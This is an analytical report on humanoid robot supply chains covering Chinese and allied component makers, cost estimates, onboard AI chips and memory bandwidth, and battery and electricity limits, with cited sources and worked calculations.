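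Chinese robot makers also buy more parts than anyone else. Chinese companies account for roughly 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide, according to IDC figures in *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026). A Chinese gear or motor company therefore has dozens of possible customers at home, while an American one has only a handful, all with small orders.

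Large orders have not yet led to highly automated factories. Chen saw one or two new automated lines in the building where Unitree makes its actuators (*I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, 2026). On the rest of the floor, people used old-fashioned machines to wind copper wire around motor cores. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025, but its machinery had a book value of only about $1.7 million, or some $50 per robot.

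That factory still makes a great many joints. Most of Unitree's robots are four-legged, usually with 12 powered joints, and about 5,500 were humanoids with 20 or more. Together, the robots would have needed roughly 400,000 actuators, more than Hyundai Mobis plans to make in a year by 2028. Because it has so little machinery, Unitree probably leaves most of the expensive gear cutting and grinding to suppliers.

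Chen concludes that Western companies can still take the lead by building the machines that make robots. His argument is plausible for motor winding, which any country could automate. But an automated winding line in Ohio would still need magnets, and its motors would still need gearboxes.

Competition among Chinese suppliers has also pushed prices down. The cost of robot hands has halved, while prices for high-precision parts have held up, according to *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026). Suppliers have less room to cut prices on parts that depend on slow grinding and long experience.

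### What China still buys from Japan and Germany

China is weakest in precision parts. The clearest figure is that three German and Japanese companies supply 90% of special ball screws. However, Chang and colleagues took this figure from a 2025 article by a Chinese fund manager, not from trade statistics, and it doesn't cover the planetary roller screws in Tesla's Optimus. They name several Chinese makers of planetary roller screws, including Hengli and Seenpin, but don't give their market shares.

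A Chinese ranking is consistent with this. ZY&YR Innovation Hub graded countries on their overall competitiveness in key components, including motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan got an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, although American companies got an A for computing and communication modules and for complete robot hands. The grades do not show how far apart the countries are, but they help explain the capacity figures, since China can make more bearings and encoders than Japan and still depend on Japan for the best ones.

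China also imports precision reducers and advanced servo motors, which can hold an exact position, according to an essay in The Wire China. The essay names Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and Schaeffler as the dominant suppliers. Its two authors work for a research institute in Taiwan and want Washington to build supply chains with its allies, so they have a reason to stress what those allies can offer. But MERICS, which has no such stake, describes much the same dependence.

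Strain-wave gears are the best test of how quickly China is catching up. Japan's Harmonic Drive long dominated the market, and Leaderdrive is the Chinese company analysts most often name as its challenger. China now makes plenty of these gears. Chang and colleagues put China's output of humanoids in 2025 at 12,800. Even with 20 gears in each, those robots would have used about 256,000, less than a fifth of the 1.4 million China shipped for robots that year. So if Chinese robot makers still buy Japanese gears, the reason is quality rather than a shortage of Chinese ones.

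It is unclear how large the difference in quality is. Coral Capital's *If The US Wants Robots, They Need Japan* (2026) claims that China still imports the vast majority of its high-end reducers from Japan. It also claims that competitors' gears often last 500 hours before the steel begins to fatigue, compared with 20,000 hours for Harmonic Drive's. Coral Capital, a Tokyo venture capital firm, does not name the competitors or explain how the gears were tested.

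The 500-hour lifespan is very unlikely to apply to gears from the leading Chinese makers, and more likely describes early or cheap copies. A robot working 16 hours a day would wear out such a gear in about a month. Chinese factories buy more than half of their new robots from Chinese companies. Many of those robots presumably contain Chinese gears, and customers would not put up with monthly breakdowns.

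The more cautious accounts agree with one another. Chang and colleagues find that Chinese suppliers are starting to break through in China's own humanoid industry, while European, Japanese and American companies still lead in global market share and make more precise parts. The market for complete factory robots looks similar, with Chinese brands leading at the low and middle levels and foreign brands such as FANUC and ABB leading at the top. Leaderdrive and its Chinese competitors have probably replaced Japanese gears in many cheaper robots, but they have made less progress where customers will pay extra for a joint that stays accurate for years.

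Even when China starts making a part it used to import, it may still have to import the machines that make it. Chinese manufacturers of RV reducers, for example, mostly import theirs. A boom in Chinese gear production would therefore increase sales for Japanese machine-tool makers, at least for a while.

Japanese and German companies in turn depend on China. Japanese servo motors need magnets, and Japan has only 3% of the capacity to make them. Both countries' companies also need Chinese customers. Foreign brands sold about 159,000 industrial robots in China in 2025, four times the total American factories installed.

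### Tesla and other American companies

American humanoid makers mostly design their own actuators. Tesla uses its own motors and gearboxes in Optimus. Agility Robotics started with ready-made motors for its robot, Digit, but had to modify them heavily and build them into its own leg units. According to McKinsey, these companies have little choice, because nobody sells a standard humanoid actuator the way some companies sell engines to carmakers, and robot startups order too few to persuade a supplier to develop one.

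A company that makes its own joints can change them quickly, keep their design secret and avoid depending on one supplier. But it also has to bear the whole cost of the factory and the engineers, which an independent supplier could spread over many customers. DIGITIMES's *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem* (2026) contrasts this in-house approach with China, where robot makers rely more on nearby suppliers. However, China's Unitree also makes its own actuators.

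An actuator that Tesla designs in-house can still contain many Chinese parts. According to China Daily, media reports have named three Chinese car-parts companies, Sanhua, Joyson and Tuopu, as possible suppliers for Optimus, though Tesla's final list is not public. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* reports that the main suppliers are expanding in China and abroad to support a plan for 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year.

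Smaller American companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) found few American alternatives for screws, reducers, motors and batteries. Some startups have smuggled robot parts into the United States in their luggage, according to a report in The Information that Ganglani cites, though this can supply only a laboratory, not a factory.

### Taiwan, Japan, Germany and South Korea

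American companies that want to avoid China have to find suppliers in neighbouring countries and Europe. Taiwan is trying to win this business, and its manufacturers are moving from single parts to complete actuator modules, or finished joints, as Lin reports in *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (2026). A robot maker that buys a module no longer has to find five suppliers and risk their parts not fitting together. The supplier earns more per joint and becomes harder to replace.

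Taiwan's Hiwin is one of the large makers of linear guides, the rails that guide a moving part in a straight line. Liao and Wang, in *TSMC, Foxconn, Hiwin, and Hota among Taiwanese firms poised to gain*, count Hiwin and the electronics assembler Foxconn among four Taiwanese companies on Morgan Stanley's 2025 list. Some Taiwanese suppliers advertise a "non-red" supply chain, meaning one without China. This is very hard for magnets, because China, Japan and the United States together have 96% of the capacity, nearly all of it Chinese.

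Japan makes the widest range of high-quality parts. Its companies could supply almost everything in a humanoid, according to McKinsey's *Japan's $100 billion opportunity in general-purpose robotics*. Yet none of the ten largest humanoid makers is Japanese, and most Japanese humanoid projects are still in research and development. Japan's share of the world's industrial-robot production also fell from 54% in 2015 to 29% in 2024. Japanese parts makers therefore have to sell a growing share of their output abroad, where they compete with Chinese companies.

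McKinsey expects simple motors and gearboxes to become cheap, interchangeable goods, and advises Japanese suppliers to make "smart joints" instead. Each joint would contain its own processor and sensors, and its software would monitor temperature and vibration to predict failures. But Taiwanese and German companies are already moving in this direction.

German suppliers have been the quickest to sign contracts. McKinsey describes a large car-parts supplier, evidently Schaeffler, that agreed three actuator partnerships within five months, with Neura Robotics in Germany, Humanoid in Britain and Leju Robotics in China. The supplier expects new businesses, including humanoids, to bring in up to 10% of its sales by 2035. Bosch will make motors and supply components for Neura, and its investment arm has formed a joint venture with the Chinese humanoid maker Galbot. Both suppliers work with Chinese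 and European robot makers. The Chinese market is too large to leave out, even though MERICS warns that Chinese companies may learn to make the parts they now buy from Germany.

South Korea's strengths are in electronics and batteries. It has 15% of the capacity for driver boards and power electronics, and LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI are among the leading makers of battery cells. Hyundai Mobis's planned actuator factory would allow the country to make robot joints too. Boston Dynamics, also part of the Hyundai group, would be an obvious customer. According to Sun, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, Chetan Ahya, still lists South Korea, Japan and the United States among the competitors that depend on Chinese components.

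### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

The most useful cost estimate is for a robot arm rather than a humanoid. SemiAnalysis estimated that building a robot identical to the UR5e, a light arm that the Danish company Universal Robots makes for working beside people, would cost about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China.

That ratio measures the cost of moving production, not of avoiding Chinese parts altogether. SemiAnalysis says that components labelled "Made in USA" often depend on Chinese parts and materials that have no large-scale alternative. An arm with nothing Chinese in it might therefore cost even more. But a company could also buy gears from Japan, bearings from Germany and modules from Taiwan, and some of these would probably be cheaper than American ones.

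Counterpoint estimates that the third version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid costs more than $60,000 to make in late 2026, with hands making up nearly 20% of the parts cost. That estimate assumes Tesla's present suppliers, many of them Chinese. If the whole robot became 2.2 times as expensive, it would cost about $130,000, but the computer's price would not rise, because Tesla does not depend on China for its chips. If only the actuators rose in price, and they made up 40 to 60% of the cost, the total would be about $90,000 to $100,000. These calculations are rough because they apply a ratio for one simple arm to a much more complicated machine, but they suggest an increase of at least half.

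Morgan Stanley estimated that a humanoid cost around $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024. It expects that cost to fall to $50,000 by 2050, and to as little as $15,000 in lower-income countries that rely more on Chinese suppliers. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from Chinese parts. But these figures are less helpful for measuring that effect, because they are long-range forecasts and compare groups of countries rather than two versions of the same robot.

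Comparing today's prices is not much more reliable. Chang and colleagues compare Unitree's G1, at about €11,650, with Optimus at roughly €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000. But the G1 is much smaller than the other two, and the Optimus price is probably one Tesla hopes to reach, since it is well below Counterpoint's estimate of what the robot costs to make.

Sun's *Tesla can't make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* quotes Chinese experts who doubted in 2025 that Tesla could reach its US$20,000 target price without Chinese suppliers. They have an interest in saying so, but Counterpoint estimates that Optimus costs three times that much to make even with Chinese suppliers, which supports their view.

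## How much computing must a robot carry, and who can supply it?

Chinese robot makers, in turn, rely on American companies for chips. Nvidia, an American chip designer, has 69% of the 2026 market for chips that run AI in robots (Liao, 2026, *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share*). Intel has 11%, Qualcomm 5% and AMD 2%. All other companies, including the Chinese ones, share the remaining 13%.

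Most robots at work today hardly need such chips. An industrial robot usually repeats a programmed path, and *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a guide for policymakers, ranks industrial robots among those that need the least computing power. A robot needs far more if it has to look at a cluttered table and work out how to pick up a cup.

### Joint loops, movement policies and planners

Engineers usually divide a humanoid's control into layers that run at different speeds. The lowest layer consists of joint loops, in which each driver board keeps its joint on target by correcting the motor hundreds or thousands of times a second. A movement policy, an AI model that turns camera images into joint positions, sets those targets, typically ten to a few hundred times a second. A larger and slower model, the planner, interprets an instruction such as "clear the table" and chooses what the robot should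 do next. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which the planner runs 5 to 10 times a second.

The loops that control the robot's joints have to run on board because they repeat every millisecond, and a message over Wi-Fi 7, a recent wireless standard, takes about 2.5 milliseconds each way.

The answer is less obvious for the movement policy. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia calculated the delay for π0, a widely used robot model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compared Jetson Thor, Nvidia's most powerful robot module, with a B100, a data-centre chip.

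| Where the model runs | Delay from camera image to movement |
|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 milliseconds |
| Nearby server (B100) over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 milliseconds |
| Nearby server (B100) over 5G | 28 milliseconds |
| Nearby server (B100) over 4G | 73 milliseconds |
| Distant data centre (B100) over 4G | 273 milliseconds |

A robot with a good connection would therefore react faster if it sent its camera images to a server. The B100 is about 16 times as fast as Thor on this model, which saves more time than the network adds. One B100 could also, in principle, serve about 16 robots at Thor's speed.

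But these calculations assume that the network always works. A factory arm that loses its connection can stop, whereas a humanoid that stops in mid-step may fall on somebody. At a minimum, a humanoid has to keep its balance, avoid people and put down whatever it is holding without outside help. Lost connections and safety are therefore better reasons than average delay for keeping the movement policy on board. Some owners also don't want camera images to leave the building.

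The planner can run in a data centre because, if the connection fails, the robot can finish its current step and wait. The Jamestown Foundation describes this as the usual compromise for humanoids, with only large-scale reasoning sent to the cloud. Splitting a single model between robot and server works less well, because the robot then has to download the model's intermediate results. For π0, Jiang and colleagues put the download time at 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G.

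When several layers share one chip, a busy planner must not slow down the movement policy. Thor's graphics processor can therefore reserve part of its capacity for critical tasks, according to NVIDIA. Qualcomm's newest robot processor has a separate "safety island" for safety functions.

### Why memory bandwidth often sets the speed

Many recent movement policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on text and pictures, which has already learned roughly what a cup looks like and what "pick up" means. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks until it produces joint positions instead of words. Google DeepMind originated the approach with its RT-2 model, according to Chang and colleagues.

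For every pass, the chip has to read the model's weights, another name for its parameters, from memory, because there are far too many to keep inside the processor. This puts a ceiling on speed:

full passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of model weights

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), take up 3.5 GB. The February 2026 data sheet for Jetson Thor (NVIDIA, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 273 GB per second, so the chip can make at most 273 ÷ 3.5 = 78 passes a second. If each parameter took 16 bits, as in many published models, the weights would take up 14 GB and the limit would fall to 19.5 passes a second.

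Thor's computing speed would allow many more passes. Producing one output takes about two operations per parameter, or 14 billion in all, and Thor can do about 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. That would be enough for some 70,000 outputs a second if the weights could be read from memory fast enough.

Many VLA models output only one number per pass. A robot with two seven-jointed arms needs 14 numbers for each movement, so at 78 passes a second it would get at most 5.6 movements a second, compared with 20 in LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks.

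Measurements support the formula. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open robot models on Jetson Thor. The slowest, VLA-0, has 3.75 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 7.5 GB, which allows about 36 passes a second. It writes out its movements digit by digit and needs 208 passes for a set of eight movements, so the formula gives a minimum of 5.7 seconds. The measured time was 6.3 seconds.

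*Characterizing VLA Models* (Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan, 2026) found the same problem in MolmoAct-7B, which is about the size of the model in the example. On Thor and its predecessor, Jetson Orin, generating the movements accounted for up to 75% of the delay, and memory bandwidth limited that stage.

### Several movements per pass

The usual remedy is to have the model output a series of movements, called an action chunk, before it takes in new camera images. Some models produce the entire chunk in one pass. If the 7-billion-parameter model in the example did this with eight movements, bandwidth would limit it to 624 movements a second instead of 5.6. Real models are much slower because they must also process the images, but bandwidth would no longer be the main obstacle.

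Other models, including π0, use a small extra network to generate movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth chunk of movements in about ten steps. The chip rereads only the small network at each step, and a longer chunk takes little more time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, on a B100, lengthening the chunk from 50 to 250 movements would add 11% to the total delay.

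These choices matter much more than the size of the model. GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's own robot model, and VLA-0 both have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, yet VLA-0 took 53 times as long in Xu and colleagues' tests. The fastest model, X-VLA, produced 30 movements in 77 milliseconds. On Thor, ten of the 19 set-ups could keep up with LIBERO's 20 movements a second. Models that output one number at a time were too slow, as were those that write out their reasoning before acting.

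Long chunks make a robot slower to react to changes. At 20 movements a second, a chunk of 50 lasts two and a half seconds, and if someone moves the cup during that time, the hand misses it. A robot can discard the rest of a chunk and start again, but then it needs more passes. It can also compute the next chunk while carrying out the current one, but its movements are then based on slightly old images.

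Better software also makes models run faster. Xu and colleagues combined many small operations into a few large ones and stored the weights in 4 bits, which cut the time per pass on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds for π0.5, π0's successor, and from 119 to 46 for GR00T N1.7. Storing the weights in 8 bits barely changed the movements, while 4 bits changed them somewhat more. After the speedup, preparing the images on the module's ordinary processor took 39% of GR00T N1.7's time, and more bandwidth would not shorten that step.

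How much computing future robots need depends on whether their models get larger or smaller. Larger models tend to do tasks more accurately. But Jiang and colleagues calculate that Thor could run a 9-billion-parameter version of π0 only 3.9 times a second and a 17-billion version 2.1 times, and that an 81-billion version would not fit in its memory. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a smaller model that runs 32 times a second in less than 1 GB of memory, although on a desktop graphics card with almost four times Thor's bandwidth.

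VerWey judges that ready-made chips already have more than enough computing power for most current robots. This is consistent with the slow results above, since most current robots do simple or scripted tasks. Limited computing power will matter more if robots have to handle unfamiliar objects at the speed of a human worker.

### What the modules offer

Advertised speeds are hard to compare. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for the T5000, the larger of its two current Thor modules. That figure is for operations on 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, the figure is 517 trillion. The table uses this stricter count for all the modules.

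The Jetson prices are for orders of at least 1,000 and come from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The figures for Tesla's current chip, AI4, come from an older analysis by SemiAnalysis. *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the speed and memory of its successor, AI5, as multiples of AI4's.

| Module | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power | Price |
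|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | 517 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 130 W | $4,999 |
| Nvidia Jetson T4000 | 300 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 90 W | $2,999 |
| Nvidia Jetson T3000 (due early 2027) | about 216 | 32 GB | 273 GB/s | about half the T5000's | – |
| Qualcomm Dragonwing IQ10 | 350 | – | – | – | – |
| Tesla AI4 | about 122 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | – | for Tesla's own use |
| Tesla AI5 (volume production in 2027) | roughly 1,000–1,200 | about 144 GB | 768–1,536 GB/s | – | for Tesla's own use |

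The T3000 is good evidence that bandwidth matters. It has less than half the T5000's arithmetic speed and a quarter of its memory, but the same bandwidth. In its July 2026 announcement, NVIDIA says the two modules run VLA models at similar speeds. The company has little reason to exaggerate this, because the claim makes its most expensive module harder to justify.

AI5 may have the largest advantage in memory bandwidth, which matters most. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* estimated its bandwidth from a photograph showing 12 memory chips, assuming they are a fast type used in graphics cards. Even the low end of the estimate would allow about 220 passes a second with the 7-billion-parameter model, almost three times Thor's limit. Tesla has not published the chip's peak speed, and Optimus will not get it until about April 2027, according to 胡 (2026),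 in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*.

Qualcomm advertises the IQ10 at 700 trillion operations a second, or 350 by the stricter count. Its product page lists no bandwidth, power or price, so buyers cannot tell from it how fast a VLA model would run. Qualcomm is working with Figure AI on the computer for Figure's next humanoids, and with Kuka, a German maker of factory robots (Qualcomm, 2026).

Several Chinese companies offer alternatives, most of them developed from chips for self-driving cars. Horizon Robotics, a supplier of such chips, spun off D-Robotics to serve robot makers, and its competitor Black Sesame has also moved into robots. Huawei offers its Ascend AI chips. XPeng puts three of its own Turing chips into its humanoid, Iron, and advertises a total of 2,250 trillion operations a second.

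XPeng's total is slightly higher than Nvidia's headline figure for the T5000, but the two companies may count operations differently, and neither figure measures how fast a robot model runs. Measured speeds would allow a direct comparison, but Xu and colleagues tested only Nvidia's module and an AMD processor, so their study doesn't show how well the Chinese chips perform.

### Why Chinese robot makers use Nvidia

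Chang and colleagues found that most of China's major humanoid makers work with Nvidia's products in some way. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies in the world to receive Jetson Thor.

Chinese robot makers also depend on Nvidia before a robot is built. Collecting training data from real robots is slow and expensive, so developers let thousands of virtual robots practise in a simulator and then transfer the learned skills to real machines. Unitree trains complex movements in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, and Galbot used Isaac Sim, a related program, to create its dataset of robotic hand grasps. Alibaba Cloud trains models with Nvidia's GR00T, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In early 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented 14 leading robotics companies, six of them Chinese, that used Cosmos, Nvidia's software for generating realistic virtual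 worlds.

Nvidia's chips are hard to replace because developers write much of the software for CUDA, the company's system for programming its graphics processors. CUDA doesn't run on other companies' chips. In a robotics forum thread called *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, one developer wrote that anyone who needs CUDA and lacks the resources to rewrite their programs has no real alternative.

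Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest how much slower a robot's models might run after a switch away from Nvidia. The AMD processor they tested has almost the same bandwidth as Nvidia's Thor, 256 GB per second. With ordinary software, it took 2 to 2.5 times as long as Thor to run π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. With the best available software for each, it took 5.7 to 7.8 times as long, because the fastest programs exist only for Thor. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, since Thor does arithmetic much faster. But even a Chinese chip with good specifications would probably lack such programs at first.

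Some companies depend on Nvidia more than others. A company like XPeng, which designs its own chips and already writes driving software for them, can move its robot models to those chips. The same work could take a startup with a few dozen engineers most of a year. Much of Nvidia's robot software is open, so Chinese developers could keep using the copies they have. But they can't copy the modules, and every new robot needs one. American export rules have so far focused on more powerful data-centre chips.

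A partnership between Nvidia and Unitree, announced on 1 June 2026, made these worries public. The two companies presented the H2 Plus, a humanoid meant as a standard starting point for researchers. Unitree supplies the body, Sharpa of Singapore the hands, and Nvidia the Thor computer, the GR00T models and the simulation software. *Nvidia deepens humanoid robotics role with Unitree and Cosmos 3* (Li, 2026) describes the partnership as part of Nvidia's wider move into humanoids.

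Lan (2026), in *Balancing robot brawn with robot brains*, a commentary in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, sets out both sides of the Chinese debate over Nvidia's partnership with Unitree. In its favour, Lan sees Nvidia's choice of Unitree over American companies such as Boston Dynamics and Figure AI as recognition of China's strength in cheap mass production. A shared design could also do for robots what Android did for phones, by letting small teams develop new skills without building a machine first. Against it, Lan points out that in personal computers and smartphones, Chinese manufacturers took on the risks of making the hardware, while American companies controlled the chips and software and earned most of the profit. Lan calls the partnership a "wake-up call" for China to develop its own robot software.

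The prices support Lan's concern. Unitree can offer a humanoid for about $10,000, and a single T5000 module costs half that. Unitree's cheapest robots can carry much weaker computers, but a Chinese company that wants to sell a cheap robot with a capable VLA model would have to pay Nvidia a large part of what it earns on each one. Whether this pushes Chinese companies towards their own chips depends on the software, because a cheaper module saves little if engineers have to rewrite all their software to run on it.

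### Factories, wafers and memory

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces Jetson Thor with its 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%*. The memory comes from Samsung or SK hynix, both South Korean. America's lead in robot computing therefore depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and an interruption there would affect both American and Chinese robot makers.

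TSMC and Samsung will each make a version of Tesla's AI5 chip, Samsung at its new factory in Taylor, Texas. Notebookcheck reports that Samsung will deliver only a small number of chips in 2026 and start volume production in 2027. Tesla will also have to divide the supply among its Optimus robots, cars and data centres. American export rules prevent Huawei from using TSMC, so it has to rely on Chinese factories with older processes.

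A million robots would need few chips by the chip industry's standards. AI5 has an area of roughly 430 square millimetres, half the largest size that chipmaking machines can print. About 130 fit on a silicon wafer, the disc on which factories make chips. If two thirds of the chips work, a million robots with one chip each would take about 11,000 wafers. A large chip factory can process several times that many in a month. Robots with three chips, like Iron, would need up to three times as many wafers, depending on the size of the chips.

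Robot modules also avoid the worst bottleneck in AI chip production. Data-centre processors need an advanced packaging method called CoWoS, which joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, and TSMC can't add capacity for it quickly enough. Thor doesn't use CoWoS, but it does compete for space on TSMC's busy 3-nanometre lines, where a robot maker's order is small next to those for phones and data centres.

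Memory is in shorter supply. At 128 GB per robot, a million robots would need as much memory as about 11 million smartphones with 12 GB each. That is still a small share of production, since more than a billion phones are sold each year. But memory makers are directing capacity to data centres, which pay more. Memory prices rose by 50 to 55% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Connect Tech, which sells computers based on Jetson modules and has an interest in persuading customers to plan ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is also discontinuing some older Jetson modules earlier than planned because it can't get enough of the memory they use.

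For robot makers, the shortage has so far mainly meant higher prices. Before the increase that Notebookcheck reported in July 2026, the T5000 cost $2,999 and the T4000 cost $1,999. Nvidia did not explain the increase at the time, and observers blamed memory. At the new price, a T5000 makes up 17% of the cost of a humanoid with $30,000 of parts, the low end of McKinsey's range. That is more than McKinsey allows for all computing and control.

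Companies can save money by fitting their software into less memory. UBTech and the German company Agile Robots each cut their memory use by up to 15 GB, so they could replace the 64 GB version of the older Jetson Orin with the 32 GB version. At the new prices, that saves $1,200 per robot.

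## Does energy limit how many robots a country can run?

A robot's Jetson Thor computer can draw up to 130 W, equal to about a quarter of the roughly 500 W that a working humanoid uses on average. Energy could limit the use of robots in three ways. A robot may be unable to carry enough for a day's work, or a country may lack the electricity to charge a large fleet or to make robots and train their AI models. So far only the first, battery capacity, is a real obstacle, and it limits how long each robot works rather than how many robots a country can run.

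### Why most humanoids stop after two to four hours

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last 8 to 12 hours, according to LG Energy Solution's *Humanoid robots are changing everyday life* (2026). UBTech gave the same range for full-size humanoids after people criticised the battery of its new U1, as reported in TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). The calculation is simple:

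running time = battery capacity ÷ average power

Figure AI's current humanoid, Figure 03, has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery, which can supply 500 W for 4.6 hours. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives a running time of five hours, which works out at an average of 460 W. Figure describes this as "peak performance", but at 460 W the robot is probably not lifting heavy loads for five hours.

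Harder work drains the same battery much faster. *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), an unsigned article, reports that Tesla's older Optimus Gen 2 has about the same battery capacity but runs for only two hours of active work, using an average of 1,150 W. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points out that standing still also takes power, because a robot on legs has to keep its balance.

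The table adds figures from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), a product announcement by AGIBOT (2026), Edwards's *UBTech unveils 'world's first' humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (2025) and IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026). Average power is battery capacity divided by running time.

| Humanoid | Battery | Running time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 hours | 460 W |
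| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | about 2.3 kWh | about 2 hours of active work | about 1,150 W |
| Unitree H1 | 0.864 kWh | under 4 hours standing | over 216 W |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | – | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | – |
| UBTech Walker S2 | two 48-volt packs | about 2 hours walking, 4 standing | – |
| AgiBot A3 Ultra | – | up to 8 hours "combined" | – |
| Agility Digit 5 (trials in 2027) | – | 90 minutes per 9-minute charge | – |

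AgiBot's eight hours may include standing around, since the company designed the A3 Ultra partly for reception and other public-facing work.

A bigger battery lets a robot run longer, but its size is limited by weight and by the space in the torso. Lithium-ion packs store roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so 20 hours of work at 500 W would take about 50 kg of batteries, while the whole A3 Ultra robot weighs 60 kg. The battery also has to deliver sudden bursts of power, because walking and lifting load many motors at once. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that the robot's controller can cut out if the battery's voltage drops too far during a burst. Cells built for high power usually store less energy, so designers have to trade peak power against running time.

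### Charging breaks, battery swaps and wear

A short running time matters less if the robot recharges quickly. Agility's Digit 4 works for two minutes per minute of charging, or at most 16 hours a day. Digit 5 should work for ten minutes per minute of charging, which would allow almost 22 hours a day. A warehouse that needs 100 robots working at all times would have to buy 150 Digit 4s but only 110 Digit 5s. Agility promises more than 20 hours a day for Digit 5, and no customer will test this before 2027. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, adds that longer workdays are useful only if the robot has enough work to do.

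Other makers have their robots swap batteries instead. Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in three minutes. If it had to wait an hour and a half for each charge, it would lose more than six hours a day, or about ten when lifting heavy loads. UBTECH also advertises a three-minute swap for the Walker S2. Samsung plans to show a humanoid in January 2027 that swaps its batteries in ten minutes, according to *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (Shaik, 2026). Swapping nearly eliminates the charging break, but the owner has to buy spare packs and charging stations.

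Neither method stops the battery from wearing out. Packs usually last 800 to 1,200 charges, according to GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*. A robot that works 20 hours a day and gets 4.6 hours from each charge would wear out a pack in six to nine months. Digit 5 would need more than 13 charges a day. If each were a full charge, an ordinary pack would last two or three months. Agility's battery supplier, the British company Nyobolt, advertises a long life, but neither company has published how many charges the battery lasts.

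### Who makes the cells

Outside China, the best-known suppliers of the cells in humanoids' battery packs are South Korean companies. LG Energy Solution supplies small cylindrical cells to more than six large robot companies. Industry sources cited in *LG Energy Solution's Batteries Power Atlas Humanoid Robot* name Boston Dynamics and Tesla among its customers. However, The Korea Times (2026) reports that securities analysts consider another Korean company, Samsung SDI, the leading candidate to supply Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

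Both accounts could be right if LG supplies the robot's batteries now and Samsung SDI takes over later. Samsung SDI is developing solid-state cells, which replace the liquid inside an ordinary cell with a solid and could store more energy in the same space. It plans to mass-produce them from the second half of 2027, according to DigitalToday. Figure assembles its own battery packs but does not say who makes the cells.

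China makes most of the world's electric-car batteries, but this helps its robot makers less than one might expect. The batteries need substantial technical changes to work in humanoid robots, and robot makers order small numbers of customised packs, so suppliers have few sales over which to spread the cost (Huang 2026, *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots*).

The total quantity of cells is small, though. A million robots with 2.3 kWh each would need 2.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of cells. Replacing worn packs could take another 3 to 5 GWh a year if the robots worked 20 hours a day. The world installed about 250 GWh of batteries on electricity grids alone in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a London think tank. A shortage of cells suited to robots is possible, but a general battery shortage would have to be caused by another industry.

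### Electricity for a million robots, and for a billion

A million humanoids drawing 500 W for 20 hours a day would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year (1,000,000 × 0.5 kW × 20 hours × 365 days), less than half the output of one large nuclear reactor. Charging losses might add a tenth. A billion humanoids drawing the same power for 12 hours a day would use 2,190 TWh a year.

Electricity demand in 2025 was 10,573 TWh in China, 4,536 TWh in the United States and 31,779 TWh worldwide, according to Ember figures reported by Switchgear Magazine. The table compares three robot fleets with those totals. The middle fleet comes from a forecast for 2040 by the research firm SNE Research, cited by LG Energy Solution, and is assumed to work 20 hours a day.

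| Fleet | Electricity a year | Compared with China's use | Compared with US use | Compared with world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.65 TWh | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| 53 million | 195 TWh | 1.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion (12 hours a day) | 2,190 TWh | 21% | 48% | 7% |

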